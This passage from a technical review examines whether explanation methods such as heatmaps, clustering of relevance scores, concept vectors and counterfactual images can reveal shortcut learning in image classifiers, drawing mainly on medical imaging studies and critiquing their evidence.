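In a well-known case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, which many people took as proof that heatmaps can reveal shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the watermark had stood out because the model relied on it or because it was bright and sharp-edged.

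They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small networks on each set, using five random splits and five random starts.

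The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermarks and dogs, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both test sets.

Clark and colleagues then applied five heatmap methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average score of a watermark pixel by the average score of a pixel anywhere in the image, ignoring plus and minus signs. A result of 2 means that the watermark received twice its share. These are the averages for cat photographs with a watermark:

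| Heatmap method | Watermark was a clue in training | Watermark was useless in training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a variant of the gradient) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (uses no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

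All five methods highlighted the watermark most strongly in networks trained on images without watermarks. In the other two groups of networks, whether the test image had a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in these ratios, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue explained 2% or 3%. This effect was statistically reliable and in the expected direction, but it would be little help to a hospital, which has one model and no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

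The researchers also retrained the networks on images with reversed coding, in which dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The images contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same in the two groups of networks trained on images with watermarks. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why. With a baseline of zero, the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, and the bright watermark now had low values.

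This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not show that a model has learned a shortcut, but heatmaps may still contain some information about the model. The AUROC of the networks that had never seen watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had one, so some of the importance that the heatmaps gave to the watermark may have been correct, even though no shortcut was involved. Ignoring the signs of the heatmap values may also have hidden a difference, since the signs were the part of the integrated-gradients maps that changed most when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

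The shortcut was also only partial, because the networks still had to use the animals to do well. In the two-object experiments of 2021, one object completely determined the label, and the heatmaps highlighted it. Heatmaps may therefore work better when a model relies entirely on a shortcut. But that comparison is uncertain, because the 2021 experiments used the gradient and guided backpropagation, which Clark and colleagues did not test. They also left out Grad-CAM and used one type of small network and no medical images.

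Their result still changes how to read the horse case. The heatmap may have drawn someone's attention to the watermark, but anyone could have found the evidence that it could act as a shortcut without a heatmap, by counting how much more common the watermark was in one class.

### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

Medical researchers have usually tested heatmaps by checking whether they highlight the area a radiologist would outline. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) combined this test with others, including randomising the model's weights, and none of the methods they tried passed every check. A 2022 study led by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and Matthew Lungren compared seven methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays. The heatmaps were consistently worse than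 radiologists at locating the abnormality, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

Newer figures are no better. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports a test on mammograms that counted how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the lesion an expert had marked. It did so 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time for two related methods. The review also cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 used explanation methods, and only one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

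These results count against using heatmaps to find lesions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether heatmaps can find shortcuts. The invented model, for example, detects a collapsed lung only by its drain, so a perfect heatmap would highlight only the drain. That heatmap would score close to zero on agreement with a radiologist's outline of the air around the lung, but it would show a developer exactly what was wrong with the model.

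A low score can mean that the heatmap is inaccurate or that it accurately shows a model using the wrong thing. It can also mean that the model uses a genuine sign of disease outside the outline, or only a small part of what is inside it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a test that separated the model's errors from the heatmap's.

The review calls a heatmap plausible if it matches what a clinician expects and faithful if it matches what the model computed. Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines measures only plausibility. Developers who choose the method that agrees best with radiologists may therefore be choosing the one least likely to reveal a shortcut.

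A heatmap on the right organ is weak reassurance for several reasons:

- The shortcut may be in the same place as the disease. A chest drain often runs through the area where air collects, and surgical ink can lie right beside a mole.
- A heatmap gives a location without saying which property of that location matters. A highlighted lung could mean that the model uses the texture of the tissue, or the way one scanner renders it.
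- The organ may simply stand out. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions on MRI scans and cancer cells on tissue slides often contrast with their surroundings, so a method that favours striking shapes would highlight them whatever the model had learned.

A heatmap also cannot highlight something that is missing. The drain-reading model treats a missing tube as a sign of health, but an X-ray without a drain has no tube to highlight. Clark and colleagues' data show the same weakness. In their first training set, a missing watermark suggested a cat as strongly as a watermark suggested a dog. But on cat photographs without a watermark, integrated gradients gave the empty area 1.11 times its share in networks that had learned the clue, compared with 1.03 times in networks that had not.

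### Cues that no region can show

Heatmaps have the most trouble with shortcuts that affect the whole image. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and its scanner makes brighter images, and a model learns to predict disease from average brightness alone:

F(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The gradient is 1/n at every pixel, so the gradient heatmap is one flat colour, which a reader might take for a technical fault. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give each pixel a score of xᵢ/n, so the heatmap is a copy of the X-ray, with the highest scores at the brightest pixels. The basic LRP rule produces the same heatmap. The heart and spine are bright on a chest X-ray, so if the model's task were to detect an enlarged heart, this heatmap would look sensible even though the model was relying only on which scanner took the image.

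Clark and colleagues tested a cue of this kind with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In one training set, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images, but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the label. The researchers fed the networks hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels so that heatmap methods could assign importance to lightness itself.

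For four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was. Lightness received more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only in networks that had learned to use lightness. A useful method should behave this way, but the effect was slight, and deconvolution had failed the watermark test.

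Cues that repeat across an image cause a related problem. In the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most squares of the image were each enough to identify the hospital. Suppose a model adds up 36 such cues and, as in the saturation example, its output reaches its maximum of 1 when any one of them is fully present. If all 36 are fully present, the gradient is zero everywhere, and covering any single square changes nothing. Integrated gradients gives each square 1/36 of the credit, or less than 3%, so no part of the heatmap stands out even though the hospital completely determines the prediction.

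Training a model so that its heatmap falls in the right place may not help either. Some medical datasets include experts' outlines of the relevant area, and researchers can penalise a model during training for relying on anything outside them. Viviano and colleagues (2021) tested several such methods in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Some helped models cope with data that differed from the training set, but the models whose heatmaps moved closest to the experts' outlines did not reliably generalise best. Viviano and colleagues suggested that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. A scanner's brightness, for example, affects the image inside the outline as much as outside it.

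## Can shortcuts be found by searching a model's explanations and internal features?

A person who reads heatmaps one at a time has to notice when one looks odd. Some methods instead compare the explanations for thousands of images, or parts of the model itself, and look for groups that differ from the rest. A person then needs to examine only those groups. In principle, this could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, even one that isn't confined to one part of the image.

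### Comparing many heatmaps at once

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019, is the method that drew attention to the watermark on the horse pictures. In the version that Pahde and colleagues use, it has four steps:

1. Choose one diagnosis, such as melanoma, and calculate a heatmap for every image with that label. Mixing diagnoses could produce clusters that merely separate one disease from another.
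2. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps. For heatmaps u and v, the cosine distance is 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 0 if the two have the same pattern and 1 if they do not overlap.
3. Group the images whose heatmaps are close together, and plot all the images as points on a flat map.
4. Look at the images in each cluster, especially small clusters far from the rest, and decide whether what they share is a sign of disease.

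The distances between heatmaps depend on where things are in the image. Suppose we divide each skin photograph into quarters and give each quarter one score. Two photographs with a timestamp in the bottom left corner might both have the heatmap (0, 0, 1, 0), so the distance between them is 0. But if one photograph has a ruler in the top left and another has one in the top right, their heatmaps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the distance is 1, as if the photographs had nothing in common.

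Anders and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by applying SpRAy to relevance scores from inside the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation works back through every layer to the pixels, so it also produces scores for the patterns each layer detects. Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest score for each pattern, wherever it occurs in the image. If one of those patterns is "ruler", both photographs now have a high score for it and end up close together. The same change makes it possible to find cues that have no location, such as brightness.

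A related method from 2024, Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX), is designed to find both common and rare model behaviours. It describes the internal scores as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical way the model reaches the diagnosis. The user sees a few example images for each prototype and its most important internal patterns.

### Comparing neurons instead of images

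The internal scores form a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. SpRAy compares the rows, but comparing the columns shows which neurons the model uses in similar ways. A person can find out what a neuron responds to by looking at the images in which it had the highest relevance. If the neurons in a group far from the others all responded to rulers, that would suggest a shortcut.

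DORA, a method from 2023, can search a model's internal features for shortcuts without a dataset. It generates an artificial image that strongly activates each neuron, records how the other neurons respond to it, and groups neurons with similar response patterns.

Single neurons can be hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. A shortcut also forms a group on the map only if more than one neuron detects it.

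### Tests on skin photographs, endoscopy, X-rays and heart traces

Pahde and colleagues tried these methods on four medical datasets. They studied artefacts already in the data and also planted one shortcut in each dataset, always in images with a single label.

| Dataset | Contents | Artefacts already present | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 skin photographs, eight types of lesion | Rulers, sticking plasters, skin markings, reflections | Black circular border, as if from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
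| HyperKvasir | 10,662 images of the digestive tract, with or without disease | Insertion tubes, mostly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert (subset) | 28,878 chest X-rays, with or without an enlarged heart | Pacemakers, mostly with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL | 21,837 ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs), 23 heart conditions | None studied | Constant high signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of cases of left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart chamber) |

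They trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer on the images, and another network on the ECGs. To check that the models had learned the planted shortcuts, they added the artefact to every test case. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.28 on skin photographs, from 0.97 to 0.60 on digestive tract images and from 0.81 to 0.42 on X-rays. On ECGs, accuracy only fell from 0.96 to 0.94, but the false alarm rate for the thickened chamber rose from zero to 43%.

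Melanoma photographs with the black border formed a cluster in the input heatmaps, but those with rulers were scattered across the whole map. Both groups formed clusters in the internal scores. DORA found neurons for rulers and white hair, and the other neuron map found neurons for rulers and a bluish tint. For other diagnoses, SpRAy on internal scores found sticking plasters on ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markings on benign keratoses (harmless growths).

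No single method worked best for every artefact:

| Artefact and network | SpRAy on internal scores | Neuron map (relevance) | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black border, ResNet50 | Cluster far from the rest | Large group far from the rest | Prototype found |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Cluster far from the rest | Group found | Prototype found |
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Cluster among the ordinary images | Group found | Prototype found |
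| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Cluster far from the rest | Group far from the rest | No clear prototype |
| Brightness, VGG16 | Cluster far from the rest | Not found | Prototype found |
| Constant ECG signal | Cluster among the ordinary cases | Group far from the rest | Prototype found, covering half the test cases |

Brightness was hard to recognise in the neuron map because a person has to look at example images to name what a neuron responds to, and slightly bright X-rays look much like any others. SpRAy and PCX had an advantage because they grouped the altered X-rays together.

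The ECG result shows that a shortcut can be too common to stand out. Half of the affected cases contained the planted signal, so it was normal for the model to use it. The same problem would arise in the invented hospital described earlier, where 490 of 500 patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. Those 490 would form the main cluster, and the ten untreated patients would be the outliers. Someone who inspected only those ten X-rays might not realise that what they lacked was a drain.

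Pahde and colleagues conclude that their methods detected every artefact they considered. This is true if an artefact counts as detected when any method finds it in any network, but a hospital needs to check one particular model. When they applied PCX to the vision transformer trained on images with planted timestamps, no prototype focused mainly on the timestamp, and medically relevant features dominated. Yet adding timestamps to the test images cut that model's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42, a serious fault that a developer relying on PCX alone would have missed.

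### Knowing the answer in advance

The researchers knew which artefacts to look for, because they had planted four of them and knew about the others from earlier work and existing labels. That is why they could recognise a cluster of rulers.

They also reported results from different layers for different artefacts. In VGG16, they used the tenth convolutional layer for pacemakers, the twelfth for brightness and the thirteenth for insertion tubes. Someone who did not know what to look for would have to search many layers and inspect the clusters from each.

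Clustering finds groups in almost any collection of images, even when the model has no shortcut. A useful test would count how many harmless clusters an expert has to examine for each real shortcut, but Pahde and colleagues don't report this. Their method also shares the weaknesses of heatmaps. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted watermarks even when the network had never seen one in training, so SpRAy could plausibly group watermarked images whether or not the model relied on the watermark. Adding the planted artefacts to test images showed that the models did rely on them. The evidence that the models used real artefacts, such as rulers and pacemakers, comes from the relevance scores.

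An expert still has to judge every cluster, and some are ambiguous. PCX found a prototype for ordinary moles that focused on red skin, and the neuron map for melanoma included the bluish tint. Either color could come from the camera or from the patient.

### Turning a few examples into a concept vector

Once a cluster has revealed a possible shortcut, Pahde and colleagues search for every image that contains it. They use a concept vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the artefact.

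Let a(x) be the list of activations that image x produces in one layer. The researchers collect these lists for images with and without a ruler and train a simple linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights form the concept vector h. The bias score of any other image is then

s = h · a(x) = h₁a₁(x) + h₂a₂(x) + …

A high score means that the image probably contains a ruler.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The first responds to rulers and to brightness, while the second responds equally strongly to brightness alone:

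a₁ = ruler + brightness
a₂ = brightness

Here "ruler" is 1 if a ruler is present and 0 if not. The best classifier uses h = (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels the brightness and leaves only the ruler value. But adding a ruler to a photograph changes only the first neuron, so the activations move in the direction (1, 0). Another way to calculate the vector, called a Pattern-CAV, gives this second direction if average brightness is the same in images with and without a ruler. For yes-or-no labels, the Pattern-CAV equals the average activations of images with the feature minus the average activations of images without it. Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's weights for finding images with the artefact, and the Pattern-CAV for describing how the artefact changes the model's activations, which matters when correcting the model.

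They measured how well the bias score ranked unseen images, and compared it with the best single neuron. Average precision, the second number in each pair below, is high only if images with the artefact fill the top of the ranking, so it is a stricter measure than AUROC when the artefact is rare.

| Artefact and layer | Concept vector: AUROC / average precision | Best single neuron: AUROC / average precision |
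|---|---|---|
| Rulers, VGG16, layer 10 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.68 |
| Brightness, VGG16, layer 10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.12 |
| Pacemakers, VGG16, layer 10 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.52 |
| Pacemakers, VGG16, layer 4 | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
| Pacemakers, ResNet50, last block | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.95 |

Concept vectors usually did better than single neurons, especially for brightness, which no single neuron in that layer captured well. The pacemaker results depended heavily on the layer, and in ResNet50's last block a single neuron did better than the vector.

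The ranking also exposed errors in the existing labels. Some of the highest-scoring images labelled as having no ruler or pacemaker did contain one, and a high-scoring photograph with no label for skin markings contained barely visible ink. Pahde and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a vector to a few known examples, having a person check the highest-scoring images and correct the labels, then refitting the vector and repeating the process. This could greatly reduce the work of labelling groups, which is the main obstacle to reporting worst-group accuracy.

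The vector can also locate the artefact within an image. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of h shows how much each neuron contributed to the bias score, and layer-wise relevance propagation can trace those contributions back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap highlights the pixels that contributed to the bias score, such as those of the ruler, instead of those that contributed to the diagnosis. For the timestamps, up to 74% of the relevance fell inside the true area. For the black border, the overlap between the highlighted area and the true area was at most 16% of their combined area, because the models responded to the edge of the black region and not to its interior. A developer who used that heatmap to mask out the border would leave most of it in place.

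A high bias score shows that the model detects the ruler, but not that the ruler affects the diagnosis. A measure called TCAV is meant to test for that effect. It is the share of images containing the artefact in which a small step along h would raise the score for the diagnosis. A share of 0.5 means no consistent effect.

TCAV can also understate a shortcut's effect. For the ECG model, the TCAV score differed from 0.5 by only 0.06, although the planted signal caused false alarms in 43% of cases without the condition. One likely reason is that TCAV measures how often the model's output would rise, but not by how much.

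### Asking a language model which features look suspicious

Newer work examines the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons, because they are easier to name, and uses a language model for some of the inspection that people did before. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for the chest-drain experiment outlined earlier, in the preprint *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The experiment's details matter for judging how much the language model discovered by itself.

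The researchers built a training set of 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, each from a different patient, and used an automatic detector to label drains. Half the X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the presence of a drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. RAD-DINO, an existing network for medical images, converted each X-ray into 768 numbers. The researchers left this network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output.

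The sparse autoencoder used only 64 of its features at a time to reconstruct RAD-DINO's output. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then gave a score from 0 to 10 to each of the 120 features most closely tied to a collapsed lung.

Twenty-four features scored 8 or more on the narrow question, about tubes and drains, and 38 did on the broader one, about any cue that is not evidence of the disease. The broader search still found drains, along with ECG leads near the shoulders, text at the top of the image and the black strip along the bottom edge. The prompt did not name any of these as the specific shortcut to find, so this search is closer to discovery than any of Pahde and colleagues' tests.

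Fel and colleagues used another 600 X-rays to turn the selected features into something that could correct the model. They ranked the images by how strongly the selected features were active, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. They then calculated the average difference in activations between the top 40% and bottom 40% of each list. Finally, they added as many as seven related directions so that the result could cover drains in different positions.

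Together, the eight directions contained almost all of the drain direction calculated from real labels. They scored about 0.98 for both questions, on a scale where 1 means they contain it completely. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.1.

Finally, they retrained the classifier with a penalty for depending on those directions. Worst-group accuracy had been 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data with equal numbers in each group. With the directions from the language model's choices, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. The two questions worked about equally well.

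These results are promising, but they depended in two ways on drain labels, which a hospital that had never thought of drains would not have. First, the 600 X-rays contained equal numbers with and without a drain, both among patients with a collapsed lung and among the others. In the original training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, so comparing the top and bottom of the list would not have separated X-rays with drains from those without. Second, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions by checking worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which requires knowing who has a drain.

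The test was also small, with 25 patients in each group. If a model is right about 14 of 25 patients, or 56%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 76%. Small differences in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, which also weakens the claim that some versions beat balanced training. Even the balanced classifier was only slightly better than guessing for its worst group.

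The features for ECG leads and image borders separated patients with and without a collapsed lung in the training images, but this does not show that the classifier relied on those cues. The low worst-group accuracy is evidence only about drains, because the researchers defined the groups by drains. To test the ECG leads, for example, they would need to compare accuracy on images with and without leads, or edit the leads out.

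### Naming shortcuts from a classifier's weights

Some models place images and words in the same internal space, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, used this property to name shortcuts. They set a classifier's starting weights for each class to the position of that class's name, trained the classifier, and looked for unrelated words that the weights had moved towards. The method does not need test images on which the shortcut fails.

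In a model that classifies everyday photographs, researchers found a link between "firemen" and the class "fire truck". They then generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen. The model recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen but in only 5.3% of those with firemen, which it usually classified as "fire truck".

Their medical test used written notes from chest examinations, so it does not show whether the method works on X-rays. The method might also miss drains as a shortcut. It first uses a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove words related to the class, and this step could discard "chest drain" because the term is closely related to a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues did examine a medical model that links images and text, MedCLIP, but they measured a drain shortcut they already suspected.

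### An attention head that looks at text in the corner

Vision transformers divide an image into small squares and combine information from them using units called attention heads. Each head gives every square a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The preprint *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 heads of one such model. One head stood out because, on the first chest X-ray tested, it gave 34.6% of its weight to a single corner square, which contained text. With 196 squares, an even spread would give each one about 0.5%.

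On 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre in 62% of cases. When the researchers replaced the text with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and stayed the same in the others. They found the same behaviour in 79% of 200 NIH X-rays, and similar heads in two other transformers.

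This is good evidence that the head responds to text in the corner. But the model was trained on everyday photographs and never learned to diagnose X-rays, so the head cannot have learned to use the text as a shortcut for diagnosis. It probably responds to small areas of high contrast, such as text.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a transformer trained on CheXpert to test whether it mattered for diagnosis. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.532). A second X-ray model also showed no significant difference between the two groups.

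The researchers interpret this as a hidden danger. They argue that the model stores information about the text in many places, so removing a few heads has no visible effect and tests of the model's output will miss the problem. But the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the diagnosis may not depend on the text. The two additional heads are also weak evidence for the researchers' argument, because they were chosen for their unusually focused attention and the researchers did not show that the heads attended to text.

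A more direct experiment would be to remove the text from each image and check whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers had already made the edited images, but they used them to measure the original model's attention instead of testing the trained classifiers' diagnoses.

### Comparing a model with one trained on balanced data

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, tried to measure use more directly, with a method called OSCAR. Also a preprint, it addresses cues that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in an X-ray. OSCAR compares three models:

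- the suspect model, which predicts the disease;
- a reference model, which predicts the same disease but learned from data in which the disease is equally common in men and women;
- a sex model, which predicts the patient's sex.

For each model, the researchers calculate Grad-CAM heatmaps for all the test images, divide the images into regions and rank the regions by importance. They take each region's median rank across all images. If the suspect model uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's.

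Some resemblance between the suspect model and the sex model doesn't indicate a shortcut, since both, like the reference model, may focus on the middle of the chest. The researchers therefore use linear regression to predict each of the two models' rankings from the reference model's, and keep only what is left over. The correlation between the two remainders, called a partial correlation, measures similarity that the reference model's ranking cannot explain.

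In the main X-ray experiment, models learned to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The suspect model's training set contained 4,975 women with an effusion, 4,975 men without one, and only 25 images each of women without an effusion and men with one. Across different ways of dividing the image, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. In a similar experiment on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, it was 0.89.

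Achara and colleagues also weakened the shortcut by adding X-rays of women without an effusion and men with one. As they added more, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell towards zero. A useful measure should fall as the shortcut weakens, so this result makes the high values more convincing.

They compared this with a common test, which trains a simple classifier to predict sex from the model's internal activations. For one network, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92 when the network's training data were heavily skewed and 0.91 when they were balanced. It predicted sex almost equally well in both cases, although sex was a useful shortcut only in the skewed data. For the other network, the AUROC was 0.88 with skewed data and 0.76 with balanced data, so the test was sometimes informative.

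The p-values are probably too small. The researchers test each correlation by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats the regions as independent. But Grad-CAM on ResNet50 produces a grid of only 49 cells for images of the size they used. They enlarge this grid and divide it into more than 49 regions, so neighbouring regions share much of the same information. The confidence intervals they compute by resampling the images do not have this problem in the same form, but they do not replace a test against chance.

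OSCAR also needs a label for each patient's sex and enough data to train a balanced model. With the same labels, a developer could calculate worst-group accuracy directly, so OSCAR mainly adds a map of the regions involved. It can test whether a model uses a patient's sex, but only after someone has identified sex as a possible shortcut.

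## What do counterfactual images reveal?

Counterfactual methods alter an image until the model's prediction changes, whereas most of the methods described so far leave the image alone and study how the model processes it. If a model labels a photograph of a mole malignant, a counterfactual is a similar photograph that the model labels benign. The differences between the two photographs suggest what the model relies on, and a person can see them without interpreting a map of scores.

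### Why the altered image has to look real

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the altered one and d is the distance between them. The model gives the diagnosis when its score f is positive, so f(x̃) < 0 means the prediction has changed. M is the set of realistic images, such as all plausible chest X-rays.

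Without the last condition, the answer is usually useless. Suppose an X-ray has 50,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted sum in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Darkening each pixel with a positive weight by 0.002, and brightening the others by the same amount, lowers the score by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 1. An X-ray that scored 0.9 now scores −0.1, so the model no longer gives the diagnosis, though nobody could see the difference between the two images. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. It shows that the model is fragile, but not whether it relies on the drain or the lung.

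To keep the altered image realistic, researchers use a second model that has learned what real images look like. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator alters images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so researchers make a counterfactual by adding noise to the original image and then removing it in many small steps, steering each step towards the new prediction. Each step also makes the image more like those in the training data, which suppresses many of the invisible changes that make an adversarial example.

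A counterfactual image can look realistic and still give a misleading account of why the model changed its answer. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones, but this shows only that the images were convincing.

### A smoother model to search

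Bender and colleagues point out that a model's score can have small, accidental dips even among realistic images. A search for the nearest change of prediction may end in one of these dips instead of finding a feature the model generally uses. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), uses a diffusion model and adds three things:

- **A smoothed copy of the classifier.** The researchers train a second network to imitate the first, using methods that even out its responses, and follow the copy's gradients. The search stops only when the original model changes its prediction.
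- **Sparsity.** At each step, SCE restores parts of the image to their original pixels and penalises the total change, so that the result differs in a few clear ways. An earlier method, ACE, restored pixels only at the end.
- **Diversity.** Each new counterfactual must differ from the previous ones. If the first removes a chest drain, the second has to leave the drain in place and change something else.

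The last addition matters when a model uses both a shortcut and a valid feature. For a model that recognised blond people in photographs, SCE produced some images with darker hair and others with more masculine faces, which exposed a shortcut based on sex.

The only medical test used tissue slides from Camelyon17, a collection from several hospitals. The researchers selected the training images so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They counted how often each method's counterfactual images changed the model's prediction, and how often the images that did so also changed the prediction of a new model trained to imitate the first. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of images for which a method found a counterfactual that changed both predictions.

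| Method | Changed the model's prediction | Of these, also changed the imitation's prediction | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% |
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 53.0% |

SCE produced the most reliable counterfactuals but found none for almost half the images. The second test may also favour SCE, because SCE itself searches an imitation of the model.

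In an experiment on artificial images of squares, removing the smoothing cut the share of changed predictions from 100% to 2%. A successor, *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), also found that smoothing helped. Using the smoothed copy of the classifier, 86.7% of counterfactuals passed a test for adversarial changes, compared with 44.4% using the original's gradients. That experiment used photographs of faces, so it is only indirect evidence about medical images.

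### Colour, texture, brightness and size

Counterfactual images can show how a feature affects a model's output, whereas heatmaps mostly show where the feature is. If a model detects an enlarged heart by its size, a counterfactual might show a smaller heart. If the model instead uses the texture of the heart's edge, the counterfactual might change the edge but not the size.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) developed a way to make counterfactual images with GANs, partly because medical images often differ in texture and structure. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) also note that heatmaps make it hard to judge features that overlap across an image, such as background texture and a colour cast.

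For the invented model that predicted disease from average brightness, a counterfactual could be the same X-ray made darker. Counterfactuals can also reveal that a model relies on the absence of something. If the model that relies on drains labels an X-ray without a drain "not collapsed", the counterfactual can add one.

But the rule that the image must stay close to the original can hide features that are spread across many pixels. Suppose the method measures distance by adding up the changes in all the pixels. Darkening 50,000 pixels by 0.1 each gives a distance of 5,000, while erasing a drain by changing 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of only 500. If either change would reverse the diagnosis, the search will tend to erase the drain. A developer who sees only that image could miss that the model also relies on brightness.

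### Dermatologists examine five skin cancer classifiers

The most thorough audit of medical AI using counterfactual images is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. The figures below come from this preprint, which was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

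The researchers examined five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless growths that look like them. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm 2018 was an earlier version of a product approved in Europe. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and the fifth was a smaller version of a competition winner.

They trained ten GANs, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection contained 20,260 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and the other contained 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained each GAN to produce realistic images that received a chosen score from the classifier and kept enough of the original for the network to reconstruct it. Training each one took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor.

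For each photograph, the GAN made one version that the classifier labelled benign and another that it labelled malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, helps cancel out any change the GAN makes to every image. Before the main analysis, two dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. The researchers then kept only photographs for which the GANs had produced usable pairs for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical ones.

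The dermatologists worked independently and did not know which version was "malignant" or which classifier it came from. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list of options for the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

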